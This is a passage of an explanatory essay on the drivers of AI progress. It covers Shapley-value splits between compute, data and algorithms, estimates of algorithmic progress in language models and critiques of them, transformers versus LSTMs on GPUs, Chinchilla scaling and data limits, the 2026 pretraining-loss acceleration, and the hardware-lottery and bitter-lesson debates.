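For models near AlexNet's size, however, the fitted effect is tiny. Ten times more compute in 2012 would have added 5.8 points, ten times more data 1.2 points, and both together 7.1 points, barely more than the sum of 7.0. The result is still consistent with the idea that chips and pictures needed each other in 2012, because all the models were tested on ImageNet, and AlexNet's 1.28 million training pictures already put the data curve at 0.856, near its top. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range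 of their models, so it cannot reliably predict how a GPU would have fared with a few thousand pictures.

### Dividing a joint gain

When two inputs work together, the credit each gets depends on which one is added first. To divide the credit, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that more computing alone raises accuracy by 2 points, more data alone by 1 point, and both together by 15.

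| Order | Credit to computing | Credit to data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing first | 2 | 13 |
| Data first | 14 | 1 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

The shares, 8 and 7, add up to the full gain, and neither input gets a larger share because it was counted first. Adding algorithms as a third input means averaging over six orders.

Shapley values do not show whether the inputs depended on each other. In a second, hypothetical system, computing alone adds 8 points, data alone adds 7, and both together add 15. The Shapley values are again 8 and 7, but adding only computing would improve the second system by 8 points and the first by just 2.

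These are some of the shares that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for real networks:

| From | To | Algorithms | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 came a few years after AlexNet, while BiT-L and ViT-e are later and much larger. Algorithms therefore mattered most in the early years, and computing and data contributed more later. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and computing have been about equally important for image recognition.

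ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned from the same ImageNet training set, so data cannot explain any difference between them. But neither network could have learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object without those pictures. A decomposition gives credit only for what changed between two systems, so data gets none here even though both networks depended on it.

The answer also depends on which systems people compare. According to Hernandez and Brown, the compute used in the largest training runs of any kind grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by a 25-fold saving in compute from better algorithms over the same years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about a fifth of that increase, although Hernandez and Brown think the 25-fold estimate is probably too low.

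### The missing measurement of 2012

Both image studies start from AlexNet, so they measure what algorithms added after the deep learning turn had begun. The revival itself was the jump from the older methods to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown did not try to measure that jump, because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's score and nobody knows how much computing one would have needed to do so. They suspect that the first system to achieve something new might represent a 100-fold algorithmic gain or more, and that their 44-fold saving may greatly understate what algorithms did for image recognition. They argue by analogy, suggesting that an early program for playing Atari games might have needed 1,000 times more computing to match AlphaGo.

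*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner test from another field, a "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that twenty years of better algorithms and twenty years of better hardware contributed about equally.

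For neural networks, a comparable test would give the winning methods of 2011 as much computing as AlexNet had, and give AlexNet's methods only the computing of the 1990s. Without such a test, the nearest evidence on the take-off comes from the Toronto team's tests of AlexNet's parts and from Karpathy's experiments with digits. In both, methods that reduced overfitting made a large difference but needed extra training steps to work.

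### Do algorithms improve with time or with computing?

Ho and colleagues applied the fitted-formula method to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months. The range of uncertainty is wide, at about 5 to 14 months in one version of the paper and 2 to 22 months in the conference version, which used a slightly lower confidence level.

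The rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues implies that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They also noted that no pair of models in their records showed even a 10,000-fold saving in compute.

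Ho and colleagues assumed that the quality of algorithms depends only on the year, so that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If those with better algorithms can manage with less data, large datasets will often go with weaker algorithms. The fitted formula will then understate the value of data and overstate how much algorithms improved from year to year.

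Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of algorithmic progress. In controlled experiments, the exponent that links data to error is about 0.37, but their fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes from this gap that they overstated the rate by a factor of about nine, which would shrink a 22,000-fold saving to roughly threefold. He stresses that the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their records. The bias could also run the other way, since laboratories with the most data may also have the best algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year looked like 93% when the bias ran one way and 16.5% when it ran the other.

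Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models to measure how much computation each well-known improvement since 2017 saved. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to a new kind of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

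That new kind of network was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage. A corrected rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the corrected rule, whose benefits depend on size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

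This changes what "algorithmic progress" means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of the models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at the size used in 2025 than at the size used in 2018, the fitted-formula method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own figures. The best transformers improved by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

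Gundlach and colleagues think that for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, a fiftieth of what AlexNet used, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over ten years. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from growing compute instead of a steady supply of new ideas. The transformer and large amounts of computing are complements, so crediting either with a fixed share is misleading.

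### Replies in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, largely accepted these criticisms in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work. He also thought that a few inventions that help more at larger scale probably explain much of the measured progress. But he objected to how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. They tested LSTMs only below 10^17 FLOP, and their estimate for 2023 applies to training runs more than 100,000 times larger. Ho still thinks that better software of all kinds cuts the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times.

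Other critics think that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much the savings from better algorithms depend on scale. The study treated the mixture of experts, an important design that sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the network, as a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimate savings of 7 and 20 times, both growing with size. It also calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7.

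A separate dispute is about whether better data should count as better algorithms. In a fitted formula, any progress not explained by computing or the quantity of data counts as algorithmic, including gains from better-chosen text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which summarises an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading for this remainder.

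For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

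Patel and Han describe the gains from better text and better recipes as mostly independent, because adding a text effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their yearly rates suggest more overlap. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold saving each year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44. A model that already has the best text gains much less from the best recipe, just as Karpathy's digit reader gained less from new methods once it had more digits to train on.

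They also caution against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Most of their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and careful filtering of text probably helps small models more than large ones. Many of the inventions they tested were meant to keep training from breaking down or running out of memory as models and clusters of chips grew, rather than to save arithmetic in a small model. Counting only the FLOP saved at a fixed size gives those inventions almost no credit, although much of the extra hardware would have been unusable without them.

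## Does the account hold for language models?

By 2007, Google had built a language model from 2 trillion tokens of web text, and Nvidia had released CUDA. Two years before ImageNet appeared, language researchers therefore had both the data and the chips central to the popular account. But neural networks did not dominate the field until the mid-2010s, after they had come to dominate image recognition. This was partly because the networks researchers used for text made poor use of graphics chips.

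### Word vectors and recurrent networks

An n-gram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so nothing it learns about one helps with the other. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues at Google addressed this by training a very simple network to guess a word from its neighbours. They kept the network's weights for each word as that word's vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The method needed a lot of text but no GPUs. It learned from 1.6 billion words in less than a day on ordinary processors.

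A vector describes one word, and translation needs whole sentences. For these, researchers turned to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. After word t the state is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the vector of the new word and f is a layer that uses the same weights at every word. The most successful kind was the LSTM, which has extra weights that control what the state keeps and what it drops.

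In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of the three winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and two colleagues at Google used LSTMs to translate English into French. One network encoded the English sentence as a hidden state, and another generated the French from it. Five such systems, with their predictions averaged, scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. A standard statistical system scored 33.3. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs, which together processed about 6,300 words a second, less than four times the 1,700 that one GPU could process.

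### Why recurrence keeps a parallel chip waiting

A GPU can look up the vectors of all the words in a text at once, but it has to compute a recurrent network's hidden states one by one, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Each state depends on the one before it. The GPU can still split up the matrix multiplication within each step, but the matrices are too small to use the GPU's full capacity.

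Researchers could enlarge the matrices by processing many sentences in parallel, but only up to a point. The chip has to store every hidden state until the backward pass, so fewer texts fit in its memory as they get longer. The 2017 survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* listed sequential reading among the bottlenecks of the designs then in use.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their network, the transformer, relies on attention, a calculation that lets every word draw directly on every other word. Three matrix multiplications turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one word with the keys of all the words by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Each total is a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to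 1 and uses those shares to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the words, one to a row, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the word "its" in "the dog chased its tail" gets invented scores of 2 for "dog", 0 for "chased" and 1 for "tail". Leaving out the other words, the shares are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the new vector for "its" consists mostly of the value of "dog". Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that one word gets the whole share and the slope that backpropagation uses almost vanishes.

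In dot-product attention, no row of the result depends on another, so the chip can compute all the rows at once. Additive attention takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention because it could use existing fast matrix multiplication routines.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds a vector encoding position to each word's vector. A network trained to predict the next word could otherwise copy that word from the text, so a mask sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. Since the true earlier words are already known in training, the network can then predict every word of a passage at the same time. It still has to generate new text one word at a time.

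For a text of n words and vectors of length d, Vaswani and colleagues compare the kinds of layer like this:

| Layer | Arithmetic grows as | Steps that must happen in order | Steps for a signal to cross the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional, filter width k | k · n · d² | 1 | about log n with widely spaced filters |
| Attention | n² · d | 1 | 1 |

With 512 words and vectors of 1,024 numbers, attention needs half as much arithmetic as recurrence and takes one sequential step instead of 512. With 8,192 words, it needs eight times as much arithmetic as recurrence, because the number of word pairs grows with the square of the length. By 2017, Google and Facebook had also built convolutional networks for text that avoided sequential reading, so parallelism alone cannot explain the transformer's success. The transformer's other advantage was that it could pass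 a signal between any two words in one step.

*ParallelFlow* (2025) describes an unusually clear example of how a calculation's form affects its speed on a GPU. Linear transformers, a simplified type of transformer, can run either as a recurrence or as one large parallel calculation, with the same result. The recurrence takes fewer operations but is often slower on a GPU because it does little arithmetic on each number it fetches.

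Even transformers leave much of a GPU unused. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured the training of BERT, a Google transformer. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The rest went to small operations that mostly move numbers to and from memory. Arithmetic had sped up so much more than memory access that memory now limited training, as the trends in *GPU Gems 2* had suggested fifteen years earlier. By rearranging the data, Ivanov and colleagues trained BERT 1.19 times faster than with the usual software.

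### What the transformer cost to train

Vaswani and colleagues compared their systems with earlier ones on two standard translation tasks. This is a selection:

| System | English to German, BLEU | Cost, FLOP | English to French, BLEU | Cost, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
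| Best earlier average of several networks | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big size | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The transformer could train with much less computation than earlier translation systems, but the reduction depended on the model and the language. On English-to-German translation, the base transformer outperformed every earlier system in the comparison with a third of the training computation of the least demanding one. It trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. On English-to-French, which had 36 million sentence pairs instead of 4.5 million, it did worse than all of them. The big transformer did best on French with about a sixth of GNMT's computation, but on German it used as much as GNMT.

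The operation counts also measure chip time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by each GPU's estimated speed, which for the big model gives 3.5 days × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^19 operations. This method counts time when a GPU is idle as if it were spent on arithmetic. That is the right way to count for a buyer of chips, but it doesn't separate two advantages of the transformer, that it needs less arithmetic and that it keeps the hardware busy.

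### A formula for size and text

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how researchers score a language model's predictions. For example, they give the model "I really like" and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the next word, "chocolate". The average of this value over every token in the test text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

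Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the training compute. The podcast CoRecursive shows their charts under the heading "Why Throwing GPUs at It Just Worked", although one of the three charts is about text. Based on their measurements, the researchers advised laboratories to spend most of any extra computing on a larger model and comparatively little on more text.

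Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is what would remain for an infinitely large model trained on endless text, because nobody can predict every word. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for having finite text. The form extends the law of Hestness and colleagues, in which a network of fixed size stops improving at a constant γ. Here that constant is E + A/N^α, so a larger model lowers it.

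Their published constants have a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that these constants fit DeepMind's own results badly, and refitted the formula to get E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With those figures, here is the formula applied to Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its advice, and to three enlargements of it:

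| | Weights | Training tokens | Model penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the model | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| Both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The larger model lowers the loss by 0.045, the extra text by 0.043, and both together by 0.088. The joint gain is the sum of the separate ones because each penalty in the formula depends on only model size or only the amount of text, so the two do not count as complements here.

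Computing and text do turn out to be complements, because a laboratory draws on the same budget for both. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, which follows from the earlier rule that each token requires three passes' worth of multiply-and-add steps, with one step per weight. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing to train Chinchilla but no text beyond that model's 1.4 trillion training tokens, each of which it uses once.

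| What the laboratory gains | Best use of it | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the text, same computing | Leave the new text unread | 1.974 | 0 |
| 100 times the computing, same text | A model of 7 trillion weights | 1.909 | 0.065 |
| Both | 700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens | 1.886 | 0.088 |

New text doesn't help without more computing, because training on more text would mean shrinking the model, and Chinchilla already has nearly the best balance between model size and text. More computing helps without new text, but the text penalty keeps the loss above 1.892 however large the model gets, and the laboratory with both is already below that. This is the closest the literature comes to a formal version of Hsu's remark that chips and data depended on each other.

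The practical evidence was Chinchilla itself. It had a quarter as many weights as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, and learned from more than four times as much text with about the same computing. It beat Gopher on nearly every test. Laboratories have since trained smaller models for far longer than the rule suggests, because each use of a finished model takes computing in proportion to its size, which the formula omits. Patel and Han put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models, which uses up text even faster.

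### Chips designed for neural networks

Games no longer determine how these chips are designed. Google began using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in its data centres in 2015. Jouppi and colleagues, who designed it, describe a grid of 65,536 small multipliers in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip fetches each number from memory once and uses it many times. They reported that it ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its generation. It could not train networks, a capability Google added in the second version in 2017.

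In the same period, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices, to its own chips. Only two of the 66 processor clusters on its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can still run graphics programs. The popular account's phrase "first built for three-dimensional games" fits the start of deep learning well but the present poorly, since money from AI now pays for the designs.

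### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). If training sets kept growing at their past rate, the largest would reach that total between 2026 and 2032.

Reaching that limit would probably not stop progress at once. By the refitted formula, the text penalty at 300 trillion tokens is about 0.011, a seventh of Chinchilla's. This estimate is rough at best, because it extends the formula hundreds of times beyond the data used to fit it. Laboratories can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes through the same text work almost as well as fresh text, and that the benefit then fades.

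Another way to get more training text is synthetic data, which models write for other models to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that if each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare facts and phrasings disappear. Later experiments found that the damage is much smaller if synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. Patel and Han report that the leading laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far it can extend a collection of text. If it can add only a little, they argue, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, since people are "not generating more internet".

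Reinforcement learning avoids the problem more directly. The model attempts each task many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A laboratory needs tasks with checkable answers and a lot of computing, but little new text. Cireşan and colleagues had also used computing in place of new data in 2010, when they distorted 60,000 digits on a graphics card to produce 80 million.

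Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss before reinforcement learning, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is more cautious about what caused the general speed-up in that period, because developers also began to use more computing for each answer and to have models write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

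### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured the loss before reinforcement learning, using code from its own systems that it had kept out of the training text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the figures to propose loss as a common measure for safety limits. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes modern AI as a set of methods for "harnessing" a predictor trained on a very large body of data.

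The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability the models typically gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and has grown by about 17% a year since.

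Standard scaling laws suggest that steady growth in chips and text makes the loss curve flatten over time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the laboratory splits it well between model size and training text, the refitted formula predicts that the reducible part of the loss will shrink by about a quarter each year. Starting from Chinchilla, the loss would fall by 0.039 in the first year, 0.029 in the second and 0.022 in the third. Something else must have changed for the curve to steepen.

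Part of the change may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. The test also consists entirely of code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could score better without being better at predicting text in general.

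A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), offers a mundane explanation in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, it then applied two years of saved-up research at once and had spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. If this is right, the steep line is largely a delayed part of the shallow one, and the average since 2022 is roughly 0.05 a year. The flat stretch fits this explanation, since Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

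Better methods could also have steepened the curve. Many of them save more computing in larger training runs, so a larger run can lower the loss by more than a formula with fixed constants predicts. Pachocki thinks AI systems could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

The chart does not show which explanation is right, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the newest models are just much bigger. In December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He warns that loss does not capture reinforcement learning.

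An account based on chips and data has as much trouble explaining the years when prediction barely improved as the years when it improved quickly. Across the industry, the compute used to train leading language models was growing about fivefold a year, yet between 2023 and late 2025 OpenAI's models hardly improved at predicting held-out code, even though their abilities rose a great deal. The extra ability came largely from computing done after pretraining, on examples that the models generated themselves. Chips still mattered, but web text accounted for less of the gain than it had at the time of GPT-3, and how much either helped depended on whether OpenAI knew how to train the next larger model.

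## Did the hardware choose the winning idea?

Researchers judge an idea by how well it works on the computers they have, so they may reject a good idea because it runs slowly. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. By her definition, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software "and not because the idea is superior". Her main example is neural networks, which struggled for decades on CPUs and then succeeded on GPUs.

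The definition covers both hardware that only delays a good idea and hardware that lets a worse idea beat a better one for good. Dates can show a delay, but showing that a better idea lost for good would require running it on a chip that suits it.

### Ideas that waited

Hooker points out that most of the parts of deep learning existed decades before they prevailed. Schmidhuber gives early dates for several parts of AlexNet:

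| Part | Early version | Age in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1969 | 43 years |
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 | 42 years |
| Convolutional layers | Fukushima, 1979 | 33 years |
| Convolution trained by backpropagation | Alex Waibel, 1987 | 25 years |
| Random noise during training, a relative of dropout | Stephen Hanson, 1990 | 22 years |

Unsuitable chips don't fully explain the delay. ReLUs speed up training on any chip, and Karpathy's version of LeCun's 1989 network, with ReLUs and dropout, would have trained in under two weeks on the original workstation. Researchers could have run it in 1989, but nobody knew it was worth trying.

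Hooker overstates the CPU's limits. She writes that CPUs were "terribly ill-suited" to multiplying matrices because data travels to and from memory in sequence through a single channel, and that training networks with many layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". But well-written programs multiplied matrices at close to a CPU's peak speed, and Google trained its YouTube network on CPUs alone. Large networks were slow and expensive to train on CPUs, which was enough to keep most people from trying them.

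Translation is a better historical test than image recognition because researchers had huge amounts of text years before neural networks took over. According to Saphra and colleagues, the idea of encoding a sentence with one network and decoding it with another dates from 1997, and a translation system used a neural language model in 2006, but neither idea caught on. As GPUs grew more powerful, researchers revived both in 2013 and 2014, and within two years neural systems dominated the field's annual contests. Google Translate switched in 2016. Neural translation succeeded when the chips improved, as Hooker's account predicts, but new methods such as attention appeared in the same years, so better chips may not be the full explanation.

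### Machines built for neural networks

Some engineers tried to build the missing hardware. Hooker calls HipNet-1 and an analog neural network chip from 1991 promising but short-lived. Every revision needed new custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

Moore's law made the business harder. Suppose CPU speed doubles every two years, and a company sets out to build a chip ten times faster than the CPUs on sale. If the work takes three years, the finished chip is only about 3.5 times faster than the latest CPUs, and they catch up in less than four more years.

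Hooker writes that the designers of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer launched in 1985, and of Japan's Fifth Generation computers favoured logic programming. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Hooker wrongly puts the Ring Array Processor in the same category, which Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley built to train neural networks for speech recognition. So a few researchers had fast parallel hardware for neural networks around 1990, but Gaussian mixtures still dominated speech recognition for almost another twenty years.

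Unusual computers unrelated to AI also failed. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) gives the example of dataflow machines, which start each operation as soon as its inputs arrive. Yazdanbakhsh suggests that they failed because ordinary designs kept getting faster as chips gained transistors, and because customers already had software for ordinary computers. The failure of the neural machines is therefore better evidence about the computer market than about neural networks. GPUs survived because gamers were paying for them.

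### Languages built for logic

Hooker also doubts that symbolic AI would have stayed popular for so long without its advantage in programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which are well suited to logical rules. People working on neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992.

Ideas also shaped the tools, as when John McCarthy designed LISP for symbolic AI in the late 1950s. By the late 1980s symbolic AI had its own languages, its own workstations and a Japanese government programme, yet programs that counted words replaced it in language research. Those programs ran mostly on general-purpose computers, whose CPUs also suited rule-based programs well because they have elaborate circuits for handling branches. The hardware lottery may help to explain why the deep learning turn came so late, but it does not explain the statistical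 turn.

### The cost of an unusual idea

Hooker's recent example of an idea at a disadvantage is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues introduced for images in 2017. Its units form small groups called capsules. Each capsule represents part of an object, including the part's position and angle, and sends its output mainly to capsules in the next layer whose other inputs agree with it. The designers hoped this would help networks recognise objects from new angles.

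Barham and Isard argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that software for GPUs and similar chips gets its speed from a small set of large, highly tuned routines. A researcher whose idea needs a different routine must write a new one or accept slow code. Barham and Isard found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but had problems on GPUs and TPUs.

Capsules therefore took a lot of computing to study, but that is not evidence that they would have beaten ordinary networks on a suitable chip. Hooker does not claim that they would, and she concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual".

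Researchers can at least measure how well machine learning software works when it moves to a different chip. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues tested more than 60 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. The table shows the share of functions that failed at least some of their tests.

| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
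|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 35 ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Some of these tests took less than a millisecond on the GPU, so the TPU's start-up time may exaggerate the slowdown. The TPU ran almost all of JAX, which Google had designed with TPUs in mind, and ran 92% of the JAX functions faster than the GPU did. The obstacle for PyTorch was therefore mostly software, which Hooker includes in the definition of the hardware lottery.

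These measurements describe the 2020s, when companies design chips around neural networks that already make money. Hooker cites an estimate that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for ideas they expect to last. The hardware lottery probably has a stronger effect now than when neural networks were out of favor.

### The bitter lesson

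Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also thinks that computing decided which ideas won, but unlike Hooker, he attributes this to a general rule rather than luck. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". By his account, researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computing overtakes the program.

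Sutton thinks researchers repeat the mistake because they treat computing power as fixed. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but a thousandfold over 20 years. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge, and that effort became irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

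Sutton emphasizes the amount of computing, while Hooker emphasizes the kind. The transformer's success over the LSTM fits Hooker's view better, because both models are general learning methods and the transformer makes fuller use of a GPU. But rivals of neural networks, such as support vector machines, could also run on GPUs, and their hand-designed features limited how much they gained from extra computing.

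*The Bitter Lesson* relies on examples from four fields that Sutton chose. Computing eventually won in all four, so they cannot show how often it wins. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) criticizes people on all sides for arguing mostly by "assertion and isolated demonstration". Sutton's rule also has no deadline, so wherever built-in knowledge is still ahead, he can answer that computing has not grown enough yet.

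The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only moved their ingenuity into designing the networks, the training sets and the chips. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computing. Later results weaken this example, because vision transformers assume much less about position and can still match or beat convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of pictures.

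Physics gives Brooks better support. Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particles and forces on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but solvable with built-in symmetries. A symmetry is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves the physics the same. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought Sutton's lesson applied more where such knowledge is weak. Hand-written rules about grammar or spam often rule out the right answer, which an exact symmetry never does.

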